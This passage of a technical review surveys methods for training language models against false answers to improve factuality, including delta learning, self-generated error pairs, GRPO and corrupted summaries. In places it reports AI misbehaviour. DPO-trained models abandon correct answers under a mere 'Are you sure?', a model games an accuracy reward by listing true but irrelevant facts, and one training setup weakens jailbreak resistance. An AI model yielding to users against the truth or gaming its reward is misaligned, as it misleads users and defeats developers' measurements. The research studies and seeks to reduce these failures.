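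A higher PopQA score does not prove better recall. The scorer apparently checks whether the response contains the expected answer and does not penalize false statements next to it, so a model can gain by naming more candidates or by guessing where it used to abstain. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, then removed some or all of the improvement, and two models ended below their SFT scores. The Instruct models also improved on SimpleQA after DPO, but they could search the web during that test, so it did not measure memory.

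The Instruct data also show how much a weak rejected answer can matter. The developers first had GPT-4.1 choose among answers that mostly came from strong models, and the resulting pairs were no better than their older data. The pairs became useful only after the developers included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, they also dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens, because larger models tend to write longer answers and the model being trained was learning to do the same.

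SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025, used the same combination of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B for its reasoning mode, and *Olmo 3* cites it as a precedent. This is evidence that the method has spread, but not that it improves recall.

Poor results from training on the Olmo 3 Think pairs can come from the training set-up. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only some parts of the network. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than SFT had, a drop the developers had not seen in an ordinary model. They had tuned the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the parts for stages with much higher learning rates. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the quality of answers and preserved reasoning.

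### Learning who wrote the answer

The main objection to a fixed pair of generators is that the target model can learn to recognise which one wrote an answer. Curci and colleagues give the formula Acc = ½ + ½ |*p*<sub>c</sub> − *p*<sub>r</sub>|, where *p*<sub>c</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> are the rates at which a feature appears in chosen and rejected answers, and Acc is how often that feature alone identifies the chosen answer. The gap between the two rates can be zero overall and still be large within each subject.

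Suppose the larger model uses numbered lists in 70% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, while the smaller model uses them in 20% and 70%. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, each model uses lists 45% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 75% within each kind of prompt, where the gap is 0.5, but only 50% for the whole dataset, which makes lists appear harmless. The target can distinguish mathematics questions from chat messages, so it can exploit both cues.

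Using many generators weakens such cues because the generators have different tendencies. If the gap for mathematics is +0.5 in half of the pairs and −0.4 in the other half, the average gap is 0.05, and the feature identifies the chosen answer only 52.5% of the time.

In real data, Curci and colleagues found strong cues to which model wrote an answer. When they paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs. Answers in OLMo2 pairs were almost equal in length, but their formatting still indicated which model wrote them. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features scored 0.83 for one OLMo2 pair and 1 for another pair of generators, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

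OLMo2-1B-SFT was then trained on different sets of answers to the same prompts. The original dataset, which contained answers from many models ranked by an AI judge, raised the average score over four tests by 4.80 points. Five datasets that each came from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. On TruthfulQA, the original data added 4.53 points, or 37 more correct answers out of 817, and the single-pair data added 0.34 points, or about three more. Models trained on single-pair data were about 27 percentage points better at telling the chosen answers from the rejected ones than those trained on the original data. This is what one would expect if they were using the habits of the models that wrote the answers.

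The original data differed from the single-pair data in two ways, since it had more generators and also a judge. Curci and colleagues built another dataset from nine models without a judge, using the models' benchmark scores to decide which answer to prefer. The overall gain rose from the single-pair average of 0.55 points to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B. Mistral-7B did not improve. All four models gained less than they had from the original data.

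Training with nine generators changed the four targets' TruthfulQA scores by between −0.73 and +0.61 points, no better than training with single pairs. Generator diversity alone did not reproduce the original data's benefit on TruthfulQA.

### Abandoning correct answers

Blank and colleagues found a more direct threat to factuality, which is that a model can abandon a correct answer when challenged. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, and then objected to the answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong option in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after DPO.

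To find the cause, the researchers trained separate copies of the model on the two main parts of the DPO data. The GPT-judged pairs raised the rate to 21%, and the size-labelled pairs raised it to 38% in the paper's detailed results, or 35% in its main text.

The two generators also differ in how often they abandon a correct answer. Qwen3-32B does so in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%. DPO rewards whatever is more typical of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones, so the target can end up with a higher rate than either generator, much as the target in the heading experiment overshot both of its examples. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models.

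A reversed control supports this explanation. When Blank and colleagues used the same answers but made Qwen3-0.6B's the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. But accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test that supplied the questions, fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model had become wordy and often ran out of space before naming an option.

The training data contain almost no examples of the behaviour. Among roughly 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and even in those the two answers differed only in quality. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, the other answer was the preferred one about 89% of the time. Checking each pair for truth would therefore not remove the problem. Discarding the 60,000 examples that an attribution method linked most closely to the problem did not remove it either.

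Geng and colleagues had seen a similar transfer in safety tests. They trained a model to prefer Qwen2.5 3B's answers to Qwen2.5 1.5B's, and its average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so its answers were a step in the wrong direction. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so only part of the drop can be due to the Qwen pair.

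### How defenders can reply

Defenders of delta learning can point out that some of the pairs in Curci and colleagues' experiments were badly matched to the target. When the target was OLMo2-1B-SFT, two of the five pairs used OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the same model after further training, as the rejected model, and a third used Gemma2-9B. With these three pairs, the target was learning to avoid answers that were probably better than its own, as in the two failures Geng and colleagues reported. All three lowered the average. The two pairs that rejected Qwen3-0.6B raised the average by 0.46 and 0.67 points and TruthfulQA by 1.10 and 1.59 points.

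This reply is only a partial answer. Even the better pairs produced far smaller gains than the original data. The pattern also did not hold for Qwen2-1.5B, which gained most from pairs that preferred OLMo2-32B's outputs to OLMo2-1B's, and very little from pairs that used Qwen3-0.6B's outputs as the rejected examples.

Geng and colleagues compared data from a single pair of models with judged data from many generators, and found no overall disadvantage to the single-pair data when training two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues mostly saw little benefit from a single pair, but they also trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so model size alone does not explain the disagreement. The two groups used different prompts, starting models and training settings. Curci and colleagues found that training on single-pair data required unusually low learning rates to avoid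 seriously damaging the model. They also acknowledge that they did not remove the stylistic cues directly, so the link between those cues and the poor scores is an inference.

Developers can also combine different kinds of pairs. The Olmo 3 developers found that size-labelled and GPT-judged pairs gave complementary gains, and their length filter removes one of the obvious cues. But the mixture only partly reduced the tendency to abandon correct answers, from about 38% with size-labelled pairs alone to 32% with the full dataset. The rate before DPO was 12%.

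Choosing a better pair of generators worked well in one case. OLMo2-32B abandons correct answers less often than OLMo2-7B (27% against 46%). When Blank and colleagues used OLMo2-32B's answers as chosen and OLMo2-7B's as rejected, the target model's rate stayed at 12% and its MMLU accuracy rose slightly. Developers can screen generators this way only for traits that someone has thought to measure.

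Blank and colleagues tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so they did not report whether a model that gives in more easily also corrects more of its mistakes. DPO made the model more likely to give in to vague objections, but when the objection named a particular wrong option, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after training.

### Subtracting a hallucinating model

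A related method uses false answers without training the target against them. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (2023), Zhang, Cui and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the target on false text so that it hallucinates more. They then run both models together and penalise tokens that the hallucinating copy favours. In its basic form, each possible token *i* gets the score

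$$
\text{score}_i = \gamma \ln p_i - \ln q_i ,
$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability from the original model, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the probability from the hallucinating one, and γ controls how much weight the original model has. Only tokens that the original model finds reasonably likely are eligible, since otherwise a nonsensical token could win just because the hallucinating copy almost never produces it.

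Suppose the original model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.60, and γ is 2. Each token's new probability is proportional to *p*²/*q*. If the hallucinating copy gives Canberra 0.05 and Sydney 0.85, the values are 1.80 and 0.42, so Canberra now leads by about four to one. If a small model that prefers Perth replaces the copy and gives Canberra 0.10 and Sydney 0.20, the values are 0.90 and 1.80, so Sydney keeps its two-to-one lead. The method needs a model that favors the target's wrong answers more strongly than the target does. An unrelated small model may be less likely to do this than a copy of the target.

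In multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the method raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat ranked the best answer first from about 37% to 46%. It also improved factual precision in biographies. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracts a smaller model not trained to hallucinate. Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat from the 13-billion-parameter version did not produce a comparable gain. The two models are fairly close in size, so this is a limited test of a small model in that role, but like the example, it suggests that being smaller is not enough. The method also requires running a second model for every token, whereas preference training adds no computation once it is finished.

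### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies isolates the effect of training against verified false answers from a small model. Geng and colleagues labelled answers by model size or by GPT-4o's rating of their overall quality. The Olmo 3 developers did not filter the rejected answers in their Think data, and the other two studies labelled the answers in their single-pair datasets by model size. Some of the rejected answers must have been true, and many of the chosen ones must have been false.

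The closest experiment that Geng and colleagues cite is by Yao and colleagues (2024), who used pairs of verifiably wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth. Training on these pairs could improve biographies and performance on a knowledge puzzle. This shows that graded errors can be useful, but the experiment does not separate the effect of a small model's errors from that of errors from other sources.

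A direct test would use verified true answers as the preferred examples and vary only the dispreferred ones. One copy of the target model would train against a smaller model's false answers, another against the smaller model's true answers to similar questions, and a third against the target model's own false answers. If the first two copies improved equally, the benefit would come from the smaller model's style or general quality rather than its errors.

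## Results of training against the model's own errors

Sampling answers from a target model is the surest way to find the mistakes it makes. Training then addresses errors that users would otherwise see, and several groups have reduced false statements this way. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from using the target's own answers as the rejected ones. Most experiments that compare a model's own answers with answers from other sources change only the chosen answers, so they provide less evidence about small generators than they first appear to.

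### The training loop

The developer samples several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. A checker splits each answer into claims and computes the share that are true. The developer then uses DPO to train the target model on pairs of answers, with the more accurate answer in each pair as the chosen one and the less accurate as the rejected one. The developer can repeat the process with the updated model.

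A few answers to one prompt can yield many pairs, because *n* answers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, minus any ties. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people, so 2,960 checked biographies could supply up to 13,320 pairs.

The loop also weights errors by how often the target makes them. If the target answers "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 60% and "Perth" 1%, ten samples give on average 16 pairs with Canberra preferred to Sydney and fewer than one with Canberra preferred to Perth.

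### FactTune and FLAME

In 2023 Tian and colleagues used the loop, under the name FactTune, to train the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. They tested two ways of scoring answers. The first, FActScore, checks each claim against Wikipedia. The second needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a language model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group of matching ones.

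The table gives the average number of correct and false claims per answer about people and medical conditions that were not in the training data.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| + DPO, Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| + DPO, confidence scores | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
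| Llama 2, SFT only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| + DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| + DPO, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

When the training pairs were scored against Wikipedia, the number of false claims fell by 61% to 69% in biographies and by 29% to 49% in medical answers, and the number of correct claims did not fall in any of the four cases. FActScore was used both to label the training pairs and to grade the results, which could have inflated the measured gains. But human raters also found a large improvement for Llama 1, with the share of correct claims rising from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers.

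Confidence scores worked almost as well for biographies but less reliably for medicine, where Llama 1 made slightly more false claims than before. The scores measure how consistently the model answers a question, not whether a particular answer is right. Two biographies that differ only in naming Canberra or Sydney get the same score because they lead to the same question. Training on these scores can therefore steer the model away from subjects it is unsure of, but it can't correct mistakes the model makes confidently.

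Tian and colleagues tested narrow tasks and did not measure general helpfulness. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did measure it, and began with a small experiment on biographies using Llama 2 7B. In one version, the model wrote both answers in each pair and FActScore ranked them. DPO then raised the model's score from 37.9% after SFT to 41.6%. In the other version, the same pretrained model wrote the chosen answers with the help of retrieved documents. Those answers were much more accurate, yet DPO lowered the score from 35.7% to 23.5%, and false claims rose to 34.9 per biography.

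The rejected answers came from the model itself in both versions, so using its own errors did not prevent the damage. Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to the chosen answers, which contained facts the model did not know. Gu and colleagues saw a similar drop when their target model had a reference document only for the chosen answers, and they suspected that the difference in prompts caused it. Either explanation would also be a reason not to pair a small model's error with an answer from a much better-informed source.

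For the full method, FLAME, Lin and colleagues moved to Llama 2 70B and a wide range of instructions. Ordinary preference training for helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, partly because answers got longer. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced it to 23.9, but a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the helpfulness-trained model only 41% of the time. FLAME uses both kinds of pair and, for questions of fact, replaces human-written SFT answers with the model's own. The FLAME-trained model made 28.5 false claims and 25.9 correct claims per biography, while the helpfulness-trained model made 24.6 correct claims. The judge preferred the FLAME-trained model's answers to the helpfulness-trained model's 51% of the time.

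No version matched the pretrained model, which scored 53.1% on biographies when given a few worked examples, compared with 47.9% for FLAME. The gains also did not carry over to multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where every model that Lin and colleagues trained ranked the best answer first on 30% to 32% of questions. Delta learning had roughly the opposite results, with large gains on TruthfulQA and small gains in recall, so the two approaches may be improving different things.

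### Scoring fresh answers during training

Later work often replaces fixed pairs with online reinforcement learning, in which the target writes new answers at every step and a checker scores them immediately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way to reason before giving a long answer. They used GRPO, which samples a group of *N* answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

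$$
A(y_i) = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j).
$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and their values of *A* are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The below-average answers serve as rejected examples, and they always come from the current model.

The reward needs care, because a model can score well on accuracy while becoming less useful. In an early run, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The full reward is

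$$
R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the new answer}],
$$

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the number of all claims. VeriScore, a checker that searches the web, supplies both counts. The constants λ and μ set the weight on detail and on relevance. The last term equals 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

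Chen and colleagues also trained a version with ordinary DPO on 3,700 pairs. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and took the pair with the widest gap in accuracy, provided their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The figures below are averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
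|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on the model's own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and the final GRPO version were almost equally accurate, at 67.8% and 68.1%. GRPO's win rate was 16.6 points higher, but most of that advantage seems to come from the relevance term, since GRPO trained for accuracy alone beat DPO by only 5.7 points. A relevance check when choosing the DPO pairs might have closed much of the gap, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

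Checking every answer with a web search is slow, so other methods prepare the evidence in advance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers with a checklist of facts and a trained truthfulness model, neither of which needs a search during training. By 2026, online training had become a standard baseline. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, compares its method with two forms of reinforcement learning, one that uses VeriScore as the reward and one that uses a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence.

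### Searching for the most likely falsehood

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for common errors, which random sampling finds by chance. It gives the target model the subject and relation of a fact from a knowledge graph. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, then produces a ranked list of answers. The method removes the correct answer and uses the most probable remaining ones, typically five or ten, as rejected examples, so the model trains against the falsehoods it is itself most likely to state.

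Because the knowledge graph supplies the chosen answer, the target never has to produce a correct answer itself. The training loss adds ordinary next-token training on the true fact to DPO. Liu and colleagues apply it to base models, before any chat training, because they found that instruction-tuned models absorbed less. They report this accuracy on PopQA:

| Model | Before | DPO alone | Training on true facts alone | Both |
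|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models worse, even though it trained them to reject the right errors. For Qwen3-4B, the share of questions with the correct answer anywhere in the beam-search list fell from 31.6% to 18.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that when the true answer starts out very unlikely, DPO lowers its loss by further reducing the false answer's probability and does little to raise the true answer's. On a second set of facts, from Wikidata, DPO alone did help, but the combination was again the best for every model.

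For the two Qwen models, adding the rejected answers improved PopQA accuracy by 8 and 10 points over training on true facts alone. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on a model's own errors helps beyond training on correct answers. The Llama gain is harder to interpret, because training on true facts alone unexpectedly left that model worse than it started. Gains this large also suggest that training covered the tested facts. If so, the scores measure how well the models learned new facts, not whether they became more careful in general. Liu and colleagues did not test another model's errors in place of the target's, so the experiment can't show that it matters whose errors are used.

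### Own answers compared with foreign ones

Most direct comparisons involve vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. For these models, a hallucination is usually an object that appears in the model's description but not in the image.

DPO does little to raise the probability of a chosen answer that is very unlikely under the target model, and Yu and colleagues argue that training on such answers also leaves the model's main falsehood in place. They consider a model whose most likely next token, *h*, is false. Training raises the probability of a correct token, *z*, that comes from outside the model. They claim that the probability of *h* minus that of any correct token *c* other than *z* never shrinks from one training step to the next.

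The proof doesn't support this claim. Its last step has the wrong sign, and the preceding lines imply that the lead shrinks or stays the same. In the four-answer example, one SFT step on "Canberra" cuts Sydney's lead over the group of other answers from 0.51 to about 0.24. With small steps, *h* stays ahead of the answers that aren't trained on, but *z* can still overtake it, as Canberra does in the example. The proof also covers only a step on a chosen token, with no rejected answer, so it has no bearing on whether rejecting a foreign error works.

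The experiments are more persuasive, though they too mostly concern the chosen answer. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V correct the target model's own descriptions with as few changes as possible, then used the corrected version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Ordinary DPO barely changed the probability the target gave the corrections. Their method, OPA-DPO, therefore first fine-tunes the target on the corrected descriptions and on reference answers to make them likely before running DPO.

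On AMBER, a test that counts invented objects, 34.7% of the descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B contained a hallucination before training. The rate was 23.2% after fine-tuning alone, 22.6% after DPO alone and 11.6% after both. The two steps together lowered the rate by 23.1 points, about the sum of their separate reductions of 11.5 and 12.1. The 13-billion-parameter version better fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO depends heavily on on-policy data, because the two steps together lowered its rate by 19.0 points, more than the sum of their separate reductions of 10.4 and 4.3.

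In a cleaner comparison, Yu and colleagues sampled five descriptions per prompt from LLaVA-1.5-7B after a first round of training and used a trained classifier to find hallucinations. In one version of the second round, the model wrote both the chosen and the rejected answer in each pair. In the other, the chosen answer was the dataset's reference answer, and the rejected answer was of the same kind as before. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, fell from 50% to 34% with the model's own chosen answers but only to 48% with the reference answers. On a larger test of image descriptions, the share with an invented object fell from 49% to 14% with the model's own chosen answers and to 24% with the reference answers.

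*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) reports results in which the rejected answers also change. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally tied to one concept. Liang and colleagues score a description by the share of its active features that the image also activates, and the higher-scoring description in each pair becomes the chosen one. They applied this score to pairs from a pool of 12 other models and to pairs sampled from the target model. The table gives AMBER hallucination rates and, in brackets, the share of the image's objects that the descriptions mention.

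| Target | Before training | Answers from 12 other models | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.6% (51.8%) | 17.2% (48.0%) | 23.8% (51.0%) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.8% (51.8%) | 17.9% (49.6%) | 20.9% (52.4%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.4% (71.2%) | 57.4% (72.5%) | 45.4% (71.1%) |

The two LLaVA models hallucinated less after training on other models' answers than on their own, but they also described less of the image. InternVL3-8B did much better with its own answers. When a language model labelled the pairs instead, all three models had lower hallucination rates after training on their own answers, by 2.6 to 10.6 points.

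Length explains part of the LLaVA result. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the median difference in length between the two answers was 52% in foreign pairs and 14% in the model's own pairs. The chosen answer was the shorter one in 76% of foreign pairs and 59% of own pairs. A model trained on the foreign pairs could therefore reduce its loss by writing shorter descriptions, which have less room for invented objects. Own pairs helped here partly because one model wrote both answers, so they were closer in style. This advantage is separate from that of training against errors the model is likely to make.

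### What applies to text-only models

The DPO loss is the same with or without an image, and the model can still learn length instead of accuracy. But an image contains the facts needed to describe it, so these vision-language experiments measure something closer to faithfulness than to recall. A vision-language model that mentions a bottle that isn't there can usually improve by relying more on the image, while a text-only model has no comparable source for a birthday it hasn't learned.

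Two text-only experiments, the biography experiment by Lin and colleagues and one by Gu and colleagues, also support training on the model's own answers. Gu and colleagues gained only about a third as much from another model's pairs as from the model's own. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the rejected answers, because Lin and colleagues changed only the chosen answers and Gu and colleagues changed both. But in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, adding on-policy pairs slightly lowered TruthfulQA scores.

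Like the delta learning studies, these experiments don't hold verified true answers fixed while varying only the source of the errors. Their failures come mainly from chosen answers that are unfamiliar to the target model. A developer could avoid unfamiliar chosen answers by using the target model's own correct answers, and still use a small model's mistakes as the rejected ones.

### Costs and limits

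Checking answers takes the most resources. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues reduced that to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 high-end GPUs, as many as they used for the GRPO training. Checking ten answers to each of 4,000 prompts, one after another, would take about 1,300 hours at the original speed and 56 hours at the faster one. Answers from a small generator would need checking too, but they would contain more errors on average.

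That difference grows as the target improves. If a model gets a question wrong with probability *e*, independently in each of *n* samples, the chance of having both a right and a wrong answer to pair is

$$
1 - (1-e)^n - e^n .
$$

If a model has the same error rate on every question, the chance that ten samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 89% at an error rate of 20% but only 18% at 2%. Real errors are less evenly spread across questions, which makes such pairs rarer. A model that always misses 2% of questions and never misses the rest yields no pairs, however often the developer samples. Yu and colleagues discarded prompts whose five answers were all sound or all hallucinated, which removed almost half of their data. Keeping those prompts raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 34% to 65%, because some of the preferred answers then contained hallucinations.

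Beam search partly solves the problem because it can produce a plausible falsehood even when the model's first answer is right. But it works better for short questions with a known correct answer than for biographies.

The other recurring drawback is a loss of detail. Training with confidence scores reduced Llama 1's correct claims per biography from 13.8 to 10.6. OPA-DPO reduced the share of an image's objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned from 51.6% to 47.9%, and Yang and colleagues describe the trained models as slightly conservative. Lin and colleagues' model gave shorter accounts of little-known people, which is arguably appropriate. Detail is not always lost, however. Wikipedia scores increased the number of correct claims in both FactTune biography tests, and so did GRPO. The smoothed accuracy term *F*/(*T* + 1) may have helped GRPO, because it gives a single true claim 0.5 and fifty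 true claims 0.98.

### A small model from the same family

A smaller model from the target's family might use less compute to generate errors that the target also makes. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, regardless of who wrote it. By that standard, a small model's "Sydney" counts as on-policy just as the target's own would, provided that the target gives it enough probability.

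Shared training data should make this more common. Liu and colleagues argue that a model often falls back on the most frequent answer to a type of question. In their example, a model learns that shoes are red from training text that mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times as often as another brand's blue ones. Two models trained on the same text should therefore tend to have the same fallback answers. Similar fine-tuning data should have the same effect, since Kang and colleagues found that a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions follow the answers it saw for such questions in fine-tuning.

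A small model's errors should match the target's most closely in short answers to questions that neither model can answer. The match should be worst on questions that the target can answer and the small model can't, which supply the extra errors that make a small generator productive. Long answers are also harder to match. If the target assigns a small model's text a log-probability only 0.1 per token lower than its own, then over 200 tokens that text is less likely by a factor of *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Any threshold would therefore have to be an average per token.

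FactTune may include an unplanned test of training on a related model's errors. Tian and colleagues write that they sampled the answers in their datasets from Llama 1 7B, but they also trained Llama 2 7B. If they reused the same answers, Llama 2 learned from Llama 1's errors, and its false claims in biographies still fell from 5.2 to 2.0. The two models are the same size, so this would show only that errors from a closely related model can work as dispreferred examples.

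The delta learning results give less support for using errors from the target's own model family. The target, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, but it gained less on both PopQA and TruthfulQA from a pair of small Llama models than from the best pair of small Qwen models. The Qwen pair may have worked better for other reasons, such as higher-quality preferred answers, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from using the same family.

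None of these studies measured the probability a target model assigns to the errors of a smaller model from its own family. Doing so would take little compute, because scoring an existing answer requires a single pass through the target and no new sampling. A developer could use the target to compute the average log-probability per token of both models' false answers to the same prompts, then keep only the small model's errors that fall within the usual range for the target's own errors.

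## Results of training against errors written on purpose

Developers can get false answers for training by inserting errors on purpose instead of waiting for a model to make mistakes. They then know that the text is false and where the error is. The rest of the text can stay unchanged, which leaves little difference in style for the target model to learn. However, the target model may never make these particular errors. Researchers have tried the method on summaries, general questions and computer code, with very different results.

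### Corrupted summaries and a model's own

Cao and Wang (2021) compared written and natural errors before DPO existed. In *CLIFF*, they fine-tuned two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, on two sets of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They made false summaries in several ways. For example, one reference summary said that a rare owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" was recovering. A rule replaced Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place in the article. BART filled gaps in the sentence without seeing the article, and its version said the owl was found "dead in London". A summariser that continued the sentence after "found" said the owl was found in the grounds of a former coal mine.

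The last source was the summariser's own output. Cao and Wang had noticed that models tend to give invented names a low probability. For example, BART falsely wrote that Wayne Rooney's testimonial match was against Manchester City, and it gave the first token of the opponent's name a probability of 0.10. It gave "Wayne", which was true but also missing from the article, a probability of 0.92. Cao and Wang therefore kept summaries that contained a low-probability name or number and treated them as false.

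Their loss compares the model's internal representations of summaries. Let **h**<sub>i</sub> and **h**<sub>j</sub> represent two correct summaries of an article, the reference and a version translated into German and back. The loss for the pair is

$$
\ell_{ij} = -\ln \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j))}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_k))},
$$

where the sum covers all the other correct and false summaries. If the two correct summaries have a cosine of 0.9 and a single false one has a cosine of 0.8 with the first, the loss is 0.64. Pushing the false one down to 0.2 reduces it to 0.40. Cao and Wang added this to the ordinary SFT loss.

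The table gives scores on QuestEval, a program that checks whether questions have matching answers in an article and its summary. For methods with two versions, the table shows the one that altered both names and relations between things.

| False summaries | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 33.09 | 32.50 | 50.94 | 50.21 |
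| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 32.64 | 50.99 | 51.03 |
| Names swapped by rule | 33.30 | 33.09 | 51.05 | 51.16 |
| Gaps filled without the article | 33.35 | 33.06 | 51.03 | 51.17 |
| Continuation by a summariser | 33.22 | 33.16 | 50.96 | 51.16 |
| Model's own low-confidence output | 33.35 | 33.21 | 51.05 | 50.85 |

Training against the model's own errors scored highest or tied for highest in three columns, and lowest among the methods using false summaries in the fourth. The differences are tiny, and QuestEval is only a rough measure of factuality. Its correlation with the share of erroneous words was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail. Human judges saw a clearer benefit on XSum. After BART was trained against its own errors, they rated its summaries more factual than those of the SFT-only model in 31% of cases and less factual in 7%. After training against summaries of other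 articles, the figures were 22% and 10%. The two methods did equally well on CNN/DailyMail. The judges did not see summaries from models trained with this loss on corrupted references, so their ratings don't show that natural errors work better than written ones.

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of errors. Cao and Wang also tried unlikelihood training, which penalises every token of a false summary. With the model's own errors, BART's score on XSum fell to 32.01 and PEGASUS's to 31.66, both below SFT alone. This may be because the penalty pushes down likely tokens hardest, and a model's own false summary consists mostly of likely tokens, which are often correct. The penalty on a token of probability *p* is −ln(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to the token's logit is *p*. In the Rooney example, it pushes down the true "Wayne" about nine times as hard as the false opponent.

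### Adding a margin for truth

Chaduvula and colleagues used errors written on purpose in DPO training. They started with about 80,000 general preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They then prompted a language model to add two or three subtle errors to correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. Of the 45,000 pairs they trained on, 20,000 had a true answer chosen over a false one. In another 15,000 both answers were true, and in 10,000 both were false.

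Their method, F-DPO, swaps the labels of any pair in which the false answer was the preferred one. It also demands a wider margin when only the rejected answer is false:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda d)\big)\big].
$$

As before, Δ = *s*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *s*(*y*<sub>l</sub>) measures how far training has moved the two answers apart. The number *d* is 1 when the preferred answer is true and the other is false, and 0 when both answers have the same label. In the main experiments, λ is 100.

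That number looks enormous, but β multiplies it. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report β. They used the software library TRL, whose documentation page *dpo trainer* gives a default of 0.1, so βλ was probably 10. The weight on a true-over-false pair in the gradient is then

$$
\sigma\big(\beta(\lambda - \Delta)\big) = \sigma(10 - 0.1\,\Delta).
$$

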